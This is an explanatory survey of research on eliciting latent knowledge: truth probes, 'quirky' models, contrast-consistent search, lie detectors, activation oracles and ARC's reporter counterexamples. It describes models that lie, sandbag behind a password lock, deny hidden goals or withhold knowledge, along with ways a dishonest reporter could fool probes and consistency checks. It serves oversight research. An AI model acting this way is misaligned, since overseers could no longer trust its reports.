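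Delay limits the use of outcomes as labels outside an experiment. Roger and colleagues expect that overseers will usually have to judge an AI's actions soon after they happen, perhaps within a week, and some actions are too dangerous to try even once. A reporter trained on past outcomes can still assess a new plan before anyone runs it. So can the tampering detectors, which need only a description of the case. But if no outcomes have ever come in for that kind of plan, nobody can check the assessment in time.

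## Reading the answer from the model's internal activity

Several of the tampering detectors were probes, and testers can also use probes on the main question. If a model has detected that a thief has taken the diamond, its activations should differ from those it has when the diamond is safe, whatever it outputs. A probe could use that difference to give the true answer even when the reporter doesn't. But someone has to train the probe on examples with known answers, which outside an experiment are again the ones people can check.

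### Training a probe

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, set out the usual recipe for a truth probe:

1. Collect simple statements, for instance about animals, cities or inventors, and label each one true or false.
2. Run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer (one stage of the network's processing) after the last word. This gives a vector *h* for each statement.
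3. Find weights *w* and an offset *b* that make the score *w*·*h* + *b* high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. Record *h* for a new statement and compute its score.

Methods differ mainly in the third step. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability and adjusts *w* and *b* until the known labels are as probable as possible. The difference-in-means method sets *w* to the average vector for true statements minus the average vector for false ones.

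A probe is a trained classifier, so it might learn the facts itself instead of reading them from the model. To check, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on the result. On new statements, these probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 AUROC. With the real weights, all four scored 1.0, so the information came from the model's trained weights.

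The model also has to represent truth consistently. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. A probe's failure on a weak model is therefore little evidence about the model's honesty.

### Three features with the same training labels

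Neither check shows *which* feature the probe has found. On statements that people can verify, "true", "what the model will say" and "what a person would say" all receive the same labels. This is the same ambiguity as with the reporter, and a toy calculation shows what determines which feature the probe finds.

Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be +1 if a person would believe the statement and −1 if not. Suppose the activations are

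*h* = *t u* + *a s v*,

where *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions of length 1 and *a* is the strength of the belief signal relative to the truth signal. On the training statements *s* = *t*, so the difference-in-means method gives weights proportional to *u* + *a v*, and the score of any statement is *t* + *a*²*s*. On a disagreement question *s* = −*t*, and the score becomes (1 − *a*²)*t*.

If *a* is 0.5, the probe ranks every disagreement question correctly. If *a* is 2, it ranks every one backwards, and if *a* is exactly 1, it doesn't separate the true answers from the false ones. The probe is perfect on its training statements in all three cases. Its accuracy on the disagreement questions depends on which feature is more prominent in the activations, which nobody chose when building the probe.

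Real activations are messier than this, but belief and truth seem able to occupy different directions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares a truth probe with one that separates claims people believed in an earlier era from claims that were false even by the standards of that era, and finds that the two directions are nearly perpendicular. The paper also warns that a truth probe may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

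*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines how probes can confuse the truth with the model's own output. Probes trained only on cases where a model answers cooperatively still detect the truth at middle layers when the model later deceives, but at later layers their readings are reversed. A score below chance is therefore poor evidence that the model no longer represents the truth, because the probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to give.

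### The quirky models

The fullest experiment on this ambiguity uses models deliberately trained to make errors. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-option questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make a systematic error when the name is "Bob". In the addition questions, Bob's sums are the correct ones with the first digit raised by one, so a model asked about "23 + 45 = 78" answers "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob.

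Mallen and colleagues also ranked the questions by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the numbers or the population of a city, and labeled the easiest quarter easy and the hardest quarter hard. In the main test they trained a probe only on activations from Alice's easy questions, which included no false answers from the model, and applied it to Bob's hard ones.

They also had to choose a layer without looking at Bob's questions. They chose the earliest layer where the probe's margin over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's margin, measured on new questions of the same kind as the training questions.

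The score is PGR with AUROC in place of accuracy. The floor is a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is a probe trained on true labels in Alice's prompts, both at the final layer. The best method was logistic regression on *contrast pairs*, two copies of each question that end in opposite answers. It recovered 89% of the gap when the probe was trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's, and 75% when the test questions were also harder. In the harder test, AUROC was 0.53 for the floor, 0.87 for the ceiling and 0.79 for the probe.

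The averages cover a wide spread:

| Questions | Rule behind Bob's answers | PGR, Alice to Bob | PGR, Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's hemisphere | East counts as north | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Sentiment of a review | Positive if it has a word from a list of positive words | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Multiplication | First digit raised by one | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | Depends only on whether there is a negation word | 0.98 | 0.86 |
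| Addition | First digit raised by one | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Squaring | First digit raised by one | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Modular addition | First digit raised by one | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Subtraction | First digit raised by one | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Science | Yes if the answer appears in the passage | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Regional capitals | Yes for the region's largest city | 1.10 | −1.03 |
| Authors of books | Yes if the first name is right | 1.54 | −2.76 |

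(The twelfth set, on city populations, drops out because all its easy questions have the same true answer.)

The alarming figures at the bottom are mostly an artefact of the measure, because Bob's errors on these two sets were hard for models to learn, which left hardly any gap to recover. For capitals, the hard-question floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so a PGR of −1.03 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, which is higher than the average probe's. The 0.40 for science and the 0.49 for subtraction are more worrying. Subtraction had a wide gap, from a floor of 0.37 to a ceiling of 0.90, and the probe's recovery fell by nearly half on harder questions.

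Mallen and colleagues trained another probe on true labels in Bob's own prompts, and it recovered 98% of the gap. So the model's activations kept the right answer nearly intact even when it gave the wrong one, and the original probe fell short because it failed to generalise. Probes at middle layers usually followed the truth, while some at later layers followed what the model was about to say.

Other choices in the set-up had smaller effects. Fine-tuning all the weights, instead of the small add-on that Mallen and colleagues normally trained, lowered the best method's PGR from 0.76 to 0.69. Varying the wording of the questions, which they tried on one model, lowered it from 0.87 to 0.83.

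This is good evidence that a model can represent the truth in a form we can read while giving a different answer. It is weaker evidence about a model that predicts a judge. Bob's errors follow a simple rule, such as looking for a negation word, and a model can apply the rule without representing anybody's beliefs. The word "Bob" also marks when the rule applies. And each model was also trained on Alice's correct answers, including on hard questions, which gave it a reason to keep working out the truth. A human simulator has no counterpart to Alice and gives the judge's answer in every context, so its reporter may never compute anything else.

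Mallen and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe a model that always uses a mechanism that doesn't track the truth but gives wrong answers only on questions nobody can supervise, and they leave this case to future work. They also propose training a model on people's preferences, with nothing in the prompt to show which labels are unreliable, and then using a probe to catch answers that reproduce a labeller's error. Any result based on planted errors raises the question of whether they resemble natural ones.

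### Detecting an unusual route to the answer

Mallen and colleagues built a second tool on the same models, an anomaly detector. It doesn't say what the right answer is, only that the model seems to be reaching its answer in an unfamiliar way. It needs no examples of false answers:

1. Train a truth probe at every layer on Alice's easy questions.
2. For each of those questions, list the probes' outputs from first layer to last, as log-odds. The list *x* traces how the apparent answer develops through the network.
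3. Compute the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each layer's output varies and how closely the layers move together.
4. For a new question, compute the distance √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)). A large distance means an unusual list.

Suppose there are only two layers, and the probe's outputs at each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between the layers. A question that gives 1.5 at both layers has a distance of about 1.5, while one that gives 1.5 at the first and −1.5 at the second has a distance of about 6.7. Neither output is unusual alone, but if a model works out the truth and then outputs the opposite, we would expect the probe to read "true" halfway through the model and "false" near the end.

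With the best probes, the detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. It was close to perfect on most sets and weaker on capitals, science and authors, where it scored 0.90, 0.75 and 0.88 with contrast pairs. The models behaved most alike for Bob and Alice on those three sets. This suggests that the detector was picking up more than the change of name, which was the same in every set.

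Even so, the score measures how well the detector separates Bob's prompts from Alice's, and Bob is sometimes right. A developer would also have to set a threshold using only easy, trusted questions, and the internal activity behind an honest answer to a hard question may look unusual too. The greater difficulty is that a human simulator, which predicts the judge on both easy and hard questions, uses the same process for both, so the detector has no anomaly to detect. The detector could catch a model that is truthful where people can check and predicts the judge elsewhere.

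### Searching for consistent answers

If labels introduce the judge's beliefs, one could train a probe without labels. Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt proposed this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), is based on the idea that knowledge obeys the laws of probability, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one.

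For each question, CCS makes a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻). It first rescales the two groups of activations so that the probe can't simply read off the last word. Then it trains a probe *p* to minimise, over all the pairs,

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises indecision, since otherwise a probe could output 0.5 for everything without penalty. If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.1 for a pair, the loss is 0 + 0.01. For 0.5 and 0.5 the loss is 0 + 0.25, and for 0.9 and 0.8 it is 0.49 + 0.64. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the experimenter still needs a few labels, or some other clue, to decide.

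The objection is that beliefs can be consistent without being knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Take any yes-or-no feature *h* of the questions, and let *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. Both terms of the CCS loss are then zero, the lowest possible value. A probe that tracks whether a layperson would answer yes can therefore score as well as one that tracks whether the answer is yes. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected loss, shows that for any CCS probe and any way of classifying the questions, there is a probe with the same loss that classifies them that way.

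These theorems leave open which probe the search will find in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. In their first experiment, they added a second feature by ending half of the prompts with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed". CCS and two other unsupervised methods had identified sentiment well on ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to chance on the modified ones. The other two methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, as did many CCS runs, some with 100% accuracy.

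The next experiment is closer to the case of a human judge. The prompt introduces a character named Alice (not the truthful Alice above) as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gives her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review is positive or negative. The probes learned to detect Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, on sorting encyclopedia articles by topic, the prompt described Alice's general outlook but never gave her answer. On articles about companies, where her outlook mattered, almost half of the CCS probes learned to detect her opinion, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting point.

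In a plot of the activations for the film reviews, the points separate mainly by Alice's opinion and, less clearly within each group, by the review's real sentiment. This matches the toy calculation with *a* above 1. However, the prompts are artificial, and an instruction-tuned model gave an equally clear result only when the text repeated Alice's opinion several times.

CCS did somewhat better on the quirky models. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones recovered 54% of the gap, which is less than the methods with labels, but they rarely followed the model's false output. A CCS probe that did well on Alice's questions could be expected to do well on Bob's. This result may differ from that of Farquhar and colleagues because they wrote the opinion, or a description of it, into the text, while a quirky model has to work out Bob's answer. However, the advantage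 disappeared when Mallen and colleagues used CCS on all the questions at once, as its inventors intended, and recovery fell to 15%. On the one model they tried with varied wording, even the version trained on easy questions recovered nothing.

Methods in which the model relabels its own data, such as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have since partly displaced *Contrast-consistent search*. The same objection applies to them. Canavan and colleagues found that the political claims they used misled most of the methods they tried, and that combining unsupervised methods with training on easy questions helped only partly.

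### A lie differs from a prediction of the judge

Much recent work asks whether a model is lying, and it is easy to take its results as answers to the question about the judge. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study from Anthropic, define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. The model need not intend to deceive anyone, or have the falsehood in mind as it writes. What it needs is a belief to contradict, and the evidence for that belief comes from its behaviour elsewhere:

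| Test setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Pressure | Answers multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user seems to want to do harm | Answers correctly when asked neutrally |
| MASK | Makes false statements when given a role that calls for them | Answers correctly without the role |
| Password Lock | Solves mathematics problems like a weaker model | Solves them properly when the prompt has a password |
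| Secret Side Constraint | Denies that it has an encrypted instruction | Follows the instruction |
| Auditing game | Denies a trained goal of exploiting flaws in its reward | Sometimes admits it when researchers write the start of its reply |

Under this definition, a human simulator would not be lying, because it gives the same false answer with or without pressure. Wang and colleagues count a falsehood that a model maintains across many contexts as a genuine error. That is sensible for their purpose, but a lie detector that is perfect by their standard could fail to flag a perfect human simulator.

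The comparison rightly limited every method to unrelated data, with no labels from the test settings, because a developer facing superhuman knowledge would have no such labels. The best way to make the models honest was to fine-tune them on examples in which a model that has been given a deceptive instruction confesses to it. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. For detecting lies, asking the model whether its own statement was false gave an average AUROC of 0.82, while an honesty-trained copy of the model reached 0.88.

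Probes did worse. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.96 for a probe that generalised between two kinds of lie in Llama 3.3 70B. With similar settings on Claude Haiku 3.5, Wang and colleagues got 0.70, which rose to 0.82 when they read only the last token of each response. The probes generalised poorly to lies about the hidden goal, and the team stopped using them. Under Harm Pressure, though, the best detector was a single internal feature for "correct multiple-choice answer", which identified every lie.

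*Telling FIBS* (2026) is much more favourable to probes. In one test, the experimenters ask a model what it believes about exam questions, pressure it to change its answer, and check whether a probe can tell if the new answer matches the belief. On models with at least nine billion parameters, one type of probe scored near the maximum. On politically motivated falsehoods, the best type scored 0.98. The probes had up to about 153,000 training examples and the models were newer, either of which may explain the difference from Anthropic's results. But on the exam questions, the larger models were also close to perfect at reporting whether they had told the truth. A probe adds little when a model will admit to a false answer if asked, but a human simulator would not admit to one, because the judge believes the answer.

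Password Lock is the setting closest to judge prediction. The model has learned to reproduce a less capable system's answers when the password is absent, much as a student might reproduce the answers of its stand-in judge. Honesty training and prompting recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure the model knows its locked answers are wrong. When they had it write the user's next message, the user it wrote objected to 77% of the wrong solutions, but also to 40% of the correct ones. To turn this setting into a test of judge prediction, an experimenter could leave out the password and train the model on the answers of judges who can't solve the problems.

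### Asking questions about activations

A probe answers one fixed question. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers any question about them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The prompt for the oracle contains placeholders, and at each placeholder they add a recorded activation vector *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, scaled to the same length:

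*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖.

It is trained on about a million examples to answer questions about the instructions a model was given, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words just before or after the recorded activations.

This is close to ARC's reporter and has the same ambiguity, because one of the yes-or-no questions is whether a statement is true. Training on neighbouring words avoids human labels, but the oracle then learns about text, which contains plenty of common opinion.

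Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on three models with secrets from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). One gives hints to a secret word without stating it, another adapts its replies to the user's gender but denies knowing what it is, and the third follows coded instructions that it won't reveal. The oracle was right 59% of the time on the coded instructions, against 52% for the best earlier method that reads activations, and 21% of the time on the secret word, against 4%. In the original study, the most effective methods wrote the opening of a reply that gives the secret away and let the model complete it, without looking inside the model. The oracles matched or beat such methods on two of the three tasks.

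An oracle can also answer correctly without drawing on the model's knowledge. In *text inversion*, it reconstructs the text that the model was reading and works out the answer from that. The screen in front of the camera would fool such an oracle. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, gave them only a name to read, and asked the oracle about the person's favourite food or sport. The oracle was right about 14% of the time on open models, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. This suggests that some of its answers, though not many, come from the model's knowledge.

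Oracles often guess without giving any sign of doubt. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found two partial remedies. An oracle asked whether a model was being sycophantic nearly always said no, so it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. When they instead ranked cases by how strongly the oracle leaned towards "yes", its AUROC was 0.83. For the secret word, they sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19% of the cases and raised accuracy from 47% to 94%. Agreement filters out only random guesses, so an oracle that had learned to report the judge's belief would still pass, because it would give the same answer every time. Extra training on narrow tasks did not lift the oracles above simple linear probes.

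Hidden knowledge is harder to extract from newer test models. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model trained to withhold what it knows about vulnerabilities in code, and to resist both prompts that try to draw the knowledge out and later tampering with the model. It withstood every elicitation method its makers evaluated, but its written reasoning showed signs of the solution it was withholding, so it still had the ability. Its makers don't claim that it reasons about its overseer case by case, and whether it would report a judge's mistaken belief as fact is a separate question.

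### A probe test for the judge's beliefs

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) comes closest to the experiment needed, with a dataset that separates what is objectively true from what the user expects. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on lies in which the user's expectations were inverted. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one.

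The toy calculation accounts for both results. If belief and truth always coincide in training, the probe's weights mix the two directions. If half of the training statements are ones on which they differ, all labelled with the truth, then the average activations for true and false statements differ only along *u*, and the belief direction drops out. But those labels are the ones that a developer lacks. For the question about the judge, the first kind of training is the one to test:

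1. Train a model on the answers of a judge with known, learnable mistakes, and keep both the judge's answers and the true ones for every question.
2. Train a probe only on questions where the two agree. Choose the layer on these questions as well, and then leave the probe unchanged.
3. Score it on disagreement questions, against the true answers and against the judge's.
4. Train a second probe on true labels for some of the disagreement questions and test it on the rest. It shows whether the truth was there to be read.
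5. Repeat all this on a copy of the model that never saw the judge's labels.

With true-or-false statements the two scores in the third step contain the same information. The judge's label is always the opposite of the true one, so an AUROC of 0.2 against the truth is exactly 0.8 against the judge. The second probe gives the number its meaning:

| First probe, against the truth | Second probe, against the truth | Likely explanation |
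|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | The probe found the truth |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | The truth is readable, but the probe found the judge's belief or the model's answer |
| Near 0.5 | Near 1 | The probe mixes features, or found one unrelated to either |
| Near 0 | Near 0.5 | The judge's belief or the model's answer is readable and the truth isn't |

With multiple-choice questions, the experimenter can also compare the probe's wrong choices with the judge's, just as they would compare a model's own wrong choices with the judge's. They can use the copy from the fifth step as the control.

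A model that has become a human simulator answers with whatever the judge would believe, so a probe for the judge's belief and a probe for the model's next answer get the same score. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends breaking the link between the symbol a model is about to write and the meaning of its answer. The experimenter can do this by telling the model to write "A" for true on half of the questions and "B" for true on the other half. To vary the answer itself, the experimenter can ask the model to reply as someone whose beliefs differ from the judge's. If a probe still tracks the judge's belief when the model answers as someone else, it has found that belief and not the model's next answer. The paper also recommends reporting results separately for true and false statements and using the same probe in every condition, because probes refitted for each one may differ for reasons unrelated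 to the model.

A high score also leaves open whether the model uses what the probe reads. Mallen and colleagues tested for use by reflecting activations across the plane that the probe draws between true and false,

*h*′ = *h* − 2⟨*h* − μ, *w*⟩*w*,

where μ is the average activation and *w* has length 1, and then letting the model carry on. Directions found by difference in means changed the quirky models' answers far more than those found by logistic regression, although the effect was fairly small at the middle layers, where the probes generalised best. In a model with a predictor, the change to look for is in the forecast. If reversing "the diamond is there" makes the model predict a different video once somebody walks over to the pedestal, the probe has found something the predictor relies on. If it changes only what the reporter says, the probe may have found the reporter's picture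 of the judge.

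## Tests that need no answer key

The tests so far have all needed some true answers, if only to score a probe. But the direct translator and the human simulator should differ in more than their answers. They do different computations and use different parts of the predictor, and their answers across cases fit together differently. A tester can measure these differences even on questions that nobody can answer.

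Christiano and colleagues wanted to use the differences in training. Training would minimise *L* + λ*R*, where *L* is the reporter's loss on the labels, *R* penalises some feature of the reporter other than its answers, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With correct labels, *L* is the same for both reporters, so training would favour the one with the lower *R*. ARC looked for an *R* that is always lower for the direct translator, but found a case where each one it tried failed.

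*R* does not need to be as robust for testing a model as for training one. Several of ARC's counterexamples are strange reporters that training would be unlikely to produce unless it penalised the ordinary human simulator, so they are less of a concern if a tester trains normally and measures *R* only afterwards.

An experimenter still needs an answer key once, to check whether a measurement works. In a small world such as the Game of Life, the experimenter can train one reporter on true labels for easy and hard cases, and another on a stand-in judge's answers to the same cases. If the measurement doesn't distinguish these two reporters, it is no use on a reporter of unknown type.

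### Size and computation time

A direct translator has to store how the predictor represents each human concept, while a human simulator has to store the concepts, the relations between them and a method of inference. A penalty on the reporter's size, such as the sum of its squared weights, should therefore favour the translator. The advantage should be greatest if the reporter answers only one kind of question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator then needs only a few concepts, but the simulator still needs most of the human's model, because almost anything in the video may affect what a person would conclude.

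As in the Game of Life version, though, the translation can become more complex than the human's model. Christiano and colleagues also give the example of counting the people in a room, where the translation gets more complicated as the predictor's physics moves from rigid objects to molecules, then to atoms and fields. To find where the translation stops being simpler, an experimenter could train predictors of several sizes and find, for each, the smallest reporter that can learn the true labels and the smallest that can learn the judge's labels. A size penalty is worth trying only where the true labels need the smaller reporter.

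Computation time looks more promising. The translator looks up a conclusion that the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to run a person's inference on the whole video to answer even one question. But in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, an answer may depend on so many of them that reading them takes longer than simulating a person.

ARC thought this counterexample was weaker than the one about size, because some tricks may be too hard to work out from the video. Such a case helps only if the predictor has already worked out the trick. With an encrypted message, for example, both reporters might fail. ARC left open whether anyone can build a training set with enough cases of the right kind.

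A tester could measure how a reporter's answering time changes with the number of plausible explanations for a video, rather than the total time. The reporter would stop as soon as it is confident, and the tester would record the number of steps it took. A human simulator should need more steps to weigh ten explanations than two, while a translator's lookup should take about as long in both cases.

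### Which stage of the predictor the reporter reads

The predictor models what happens in the vault before it models what the camera will show. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and much later the screen rips on camera. If asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, a direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has modelled the theft. A human simulator can answer "no" only once the predictor has modelled the rip, because a person who hadn't seen the rip would believe the diamond was still there.

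Christiano and colleagues therefore propose penalizing the reporter for all the computation used to produce the activations it reads. They also penalize its own computation, since otherwise it could read only the inputs and repeat the predictor's computation itself.

Their counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, a person is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not steal it. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it can show that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* the person will think so. It then reports that the diamond will be safe before the robber has touched it.

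Entrants to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) prize contest suggested limiting how many activations the reporter can read. ARC replied that the reporter may need only a few activations to work out what a person will believe, but many more to work out the truth. Developers also can't simply give each kind of question its own fixed set of activations, because a predictor might keep its facts in a list, in whatever order it found them, so that no fact has a fixed place.

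A tester can find out which stages a reporter depends on by replacing the predictor's late activations with those from a different scene. A translator that reads the early stages should give the same answer as before, while a human simulator should change its answer to fit the other scene's video. The difference between middle and late layers in the quirky models gives this idea some support, though those models had no judge to predict.

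### A reporter that fits only one predictor

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To tell whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would not work with a predictor that stores other things there. A human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues propose penalising a reporter for the number of predictors it works with.

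Nobody can count all possible predictors, so their algorithm looks for the simplest predictor with which the reporter's answers would still seem plausible to a person. If *C* measures complexity, the penalty is roughly

*C*(actual predictor) − *C*(simplest predictor that fits) + *C*(reporter).

The reporter pays for its own complexity but gets credit for whatever its answers reveal about the predictor. These invented figures show how the penalty works, and how it fails:

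| | Predictor of complexity 100 | Predictor of complexity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 100 − 90 + 40 = 50 | 5 − 5 + 40 = 40 |
| Human simulator | 100 − 20 + 10 = 90 | 5 − 2 + 10 = 13 |
| Human simulator that checks the predictor | 100 − 100 + 110 = 110 | 5 − 5 + 15 = 15 |

The reporter in the last row is ARC's counterexample. It contains a memorised copy of the predictor, spot-checks the predictor against that copy before answering, and gives nonsense if anything has changed. It therefore works with only one predictor, as a translator does. Memorising a complex predictor makes the reporter too complex, but an enormous predictor can have a short description, just as a few physical laws can govern a vast number of atoms. The translation may then be longer than the predictor's description. ARC did not consider the matter settled, because a good predictor must also capture the world's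 starting state, including everything about the people in it, which is hard to describe briefly.

The search for a simpler predictor can also go wrong, because a predictor that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will ever happen is very simple, and a reporter's answers about its forecasts will always seem plausible. The person checking therefore also has to examine conditional beliefs, such as how likely a diamond is to move once somebody has picked it up.

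A version of the test for an existing reporter takes much less work. The tester shuffles the units in one of the predictor's hidden layers and rearranges the connections on either side to match, which leaves every forecast unchanged. A translator that reads that layer now reads the wrong units, so its answers become nonsense. If the answers don't change, the reporter isn't getting them from that layer. Nonsense answers don't prove that the reporter is a translator, because a human simulator may read its copy of the video from the same layer.

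### Two scenes that differ in what the camera catches

ARC's most practical idea is to compare a reporter's answers across cases. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who notices two scenes with nearly the same actions and video, where tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that reports tampering only in the obvious case is probably predicting what people can see.

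The prize write-up has a good example. A robber puts up the screen in one second, then on the next attempt in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. Halving from one second makes the ninth attempt last 3.9 milliseconds and the tenth 2.0, so suppose that the camera misses anything shorter than 3 milliseconds. The tester asks whether the diamond is still there afterwards:

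| | Ninth attempt | Tenth attempt |
|---|---|---|
| What a person sees | The screen going up | An undisturbed room |
| Direct translator | No | No |
| Human simulator | No | Yes |

The change of answer is suspicious even if the tester doesn't know what happened on the tenth attempt, because two milliseconds should make no difference to whether the robber gets away. The two milliseconds could still matter, for example if the faster screen set off an alarm and the vault caught him.

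To rule this out, the tester can change the camera and keep the robbery the same. If the new camera misses only events shorter than 1.5 milliseconds, a person would see the tenth attempt and miss the eleventh, which lasts 1.0 millisecond. A human simulator should now change its answer one attempt later than before. A direct translator's answers shouldn't change, and neither should those of a reporter that has learned of a real alarm. If the point at which the reporter changes its answer shifts with the camera in 45 of 50 such series, its answers depend on what is visible. The tester needs to know only that the camera's speed doesn't affect what happens to the diamond, so the test requires no true answers.

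The comparison holds only if neither the robber nor the vault reacts to the new camera. The predictor also needs to have trained on video from both cameras, or errors caused by an unfamiliar format could be mistaken for a change in its estimate of what happened.

A dishonest reporter could still pass by answering as a person with a much faster camera would, reporting the theft on both attempts. It would then fail only on tricks that no camera can show, such as a perfect fake on the pedestal. The tester can add pairs of scenes with fakes, for instance with a flaw that is just visible in one scene and just too small to see in the other, but the reporter could adapt to each new kind of pair in a similar way.

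If a developer trains on such comparisons and chooses them at random, the reporter can't tell which of its answers will be compared, so it must keep each one consistent with its answers in a huge number of other cases. ARC hoped that telling the truth might then be the easiest way to stay consistent, but suspected that some set of false answers can always pass the checks, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth. Contrast-consistent search met this problem on a small scale. Christiano and colleagues also thought that the difficulty of finding those false answers might depend mostly on the human's model, so that finding them would take less computation than translation once the predictor is large enough. They called their argument "very far from watertight".

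One contest entrant used the same series of robberies to propose penalizing reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's activations have hardly changed. The Alignment Research Center objected that small changes in activations can represent large changes in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding "not" is a small change, but it should make a truthful reporter's answer jump. Changing the camera avoids this objection because it doesn't require measuring the distance between activations.

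### Correlations that shouldn't be there

Statistics can also reveal a human simulator. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber from taking the diamond, and a separate 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that everything looks fine. People know both probabilities, but they don't know that a harmless-looking action *X*, such as reading one memory location over and over, raises the chance of tampering to 49%.

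Take 10,000 cases with *X*. The diamond will look safe in about half of them, where people would expect 2%. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond thinks that either the vault stopped the robber or somebody tampered with the sensors, and finds the two equally likely. A human simulator that draws its answers from this belief will report the following:

| Cases out of 10,000 | Direct translator | Human simulator |
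|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 4,900 | about 2,500 |
| Diamond safe | 100 | about 2,500 |
| Both | 49 | about 25 |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 49 | about 625 |

(ARC puts the simulator's share of "both" at 0.5%, or 50 cases, but its assumptions imply about half that. Either is far below 625.)

The simulator reports that tampering and safety almost never occur together, because a person would think either one alone explains the picture. The translator correctly reports them as unrelated. In a real vault they might be related, since a system that tampers with the sensors may have less capacity left to stop robbers. The simulator would still make the link look more negative than it is.

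The direction of the false correlation depends on the mistake. If the diamond looks safe *less* often than people expect given *X*, the correlation is positive. A tester can find the direction without an answer key by comparing people's estimates with the predictor's forecasts.

A reporter trained against this check could learn which correlation the tester expects from a human simulator and shift its answers the other way, making them look even more consistent than the truth. This requires identifying where people's estimates are wrong, which seems to take many runs of the compute-intensive predictor. ARC replies that a model only twice the size of the human's might find most of the errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human's model, running the double-sized model repeatedly still takes comparatively little compute.

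### Rewarding answers that depend on the predictor's state

A human simulator gives the same answer about any two scenes with the same actions and video. Many contest entrants proposed to exploit this by rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, or whose answers are hard to guess from the video.

The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that earns this reward without telling the truth. It estimates how likely a person who saw the video would think it is that the diamond is safe, say 90%. It then uses the predictor's state as a random seed, scrambling the activations into a number between 0 and 1, and answers "yes" if the number is below 0.9. If two scenes with the same video give 0.35 and 0.94, it answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Its answers depend on the predictor's state but not on whether the diamond is safe.

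The reward can even favour this random reporter over a perfectly truthful one. For two scenes with the same video, the random reporter's answers differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the diamond is missing in 5% of such scenes, the truthful reporter's answers differ only 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05).

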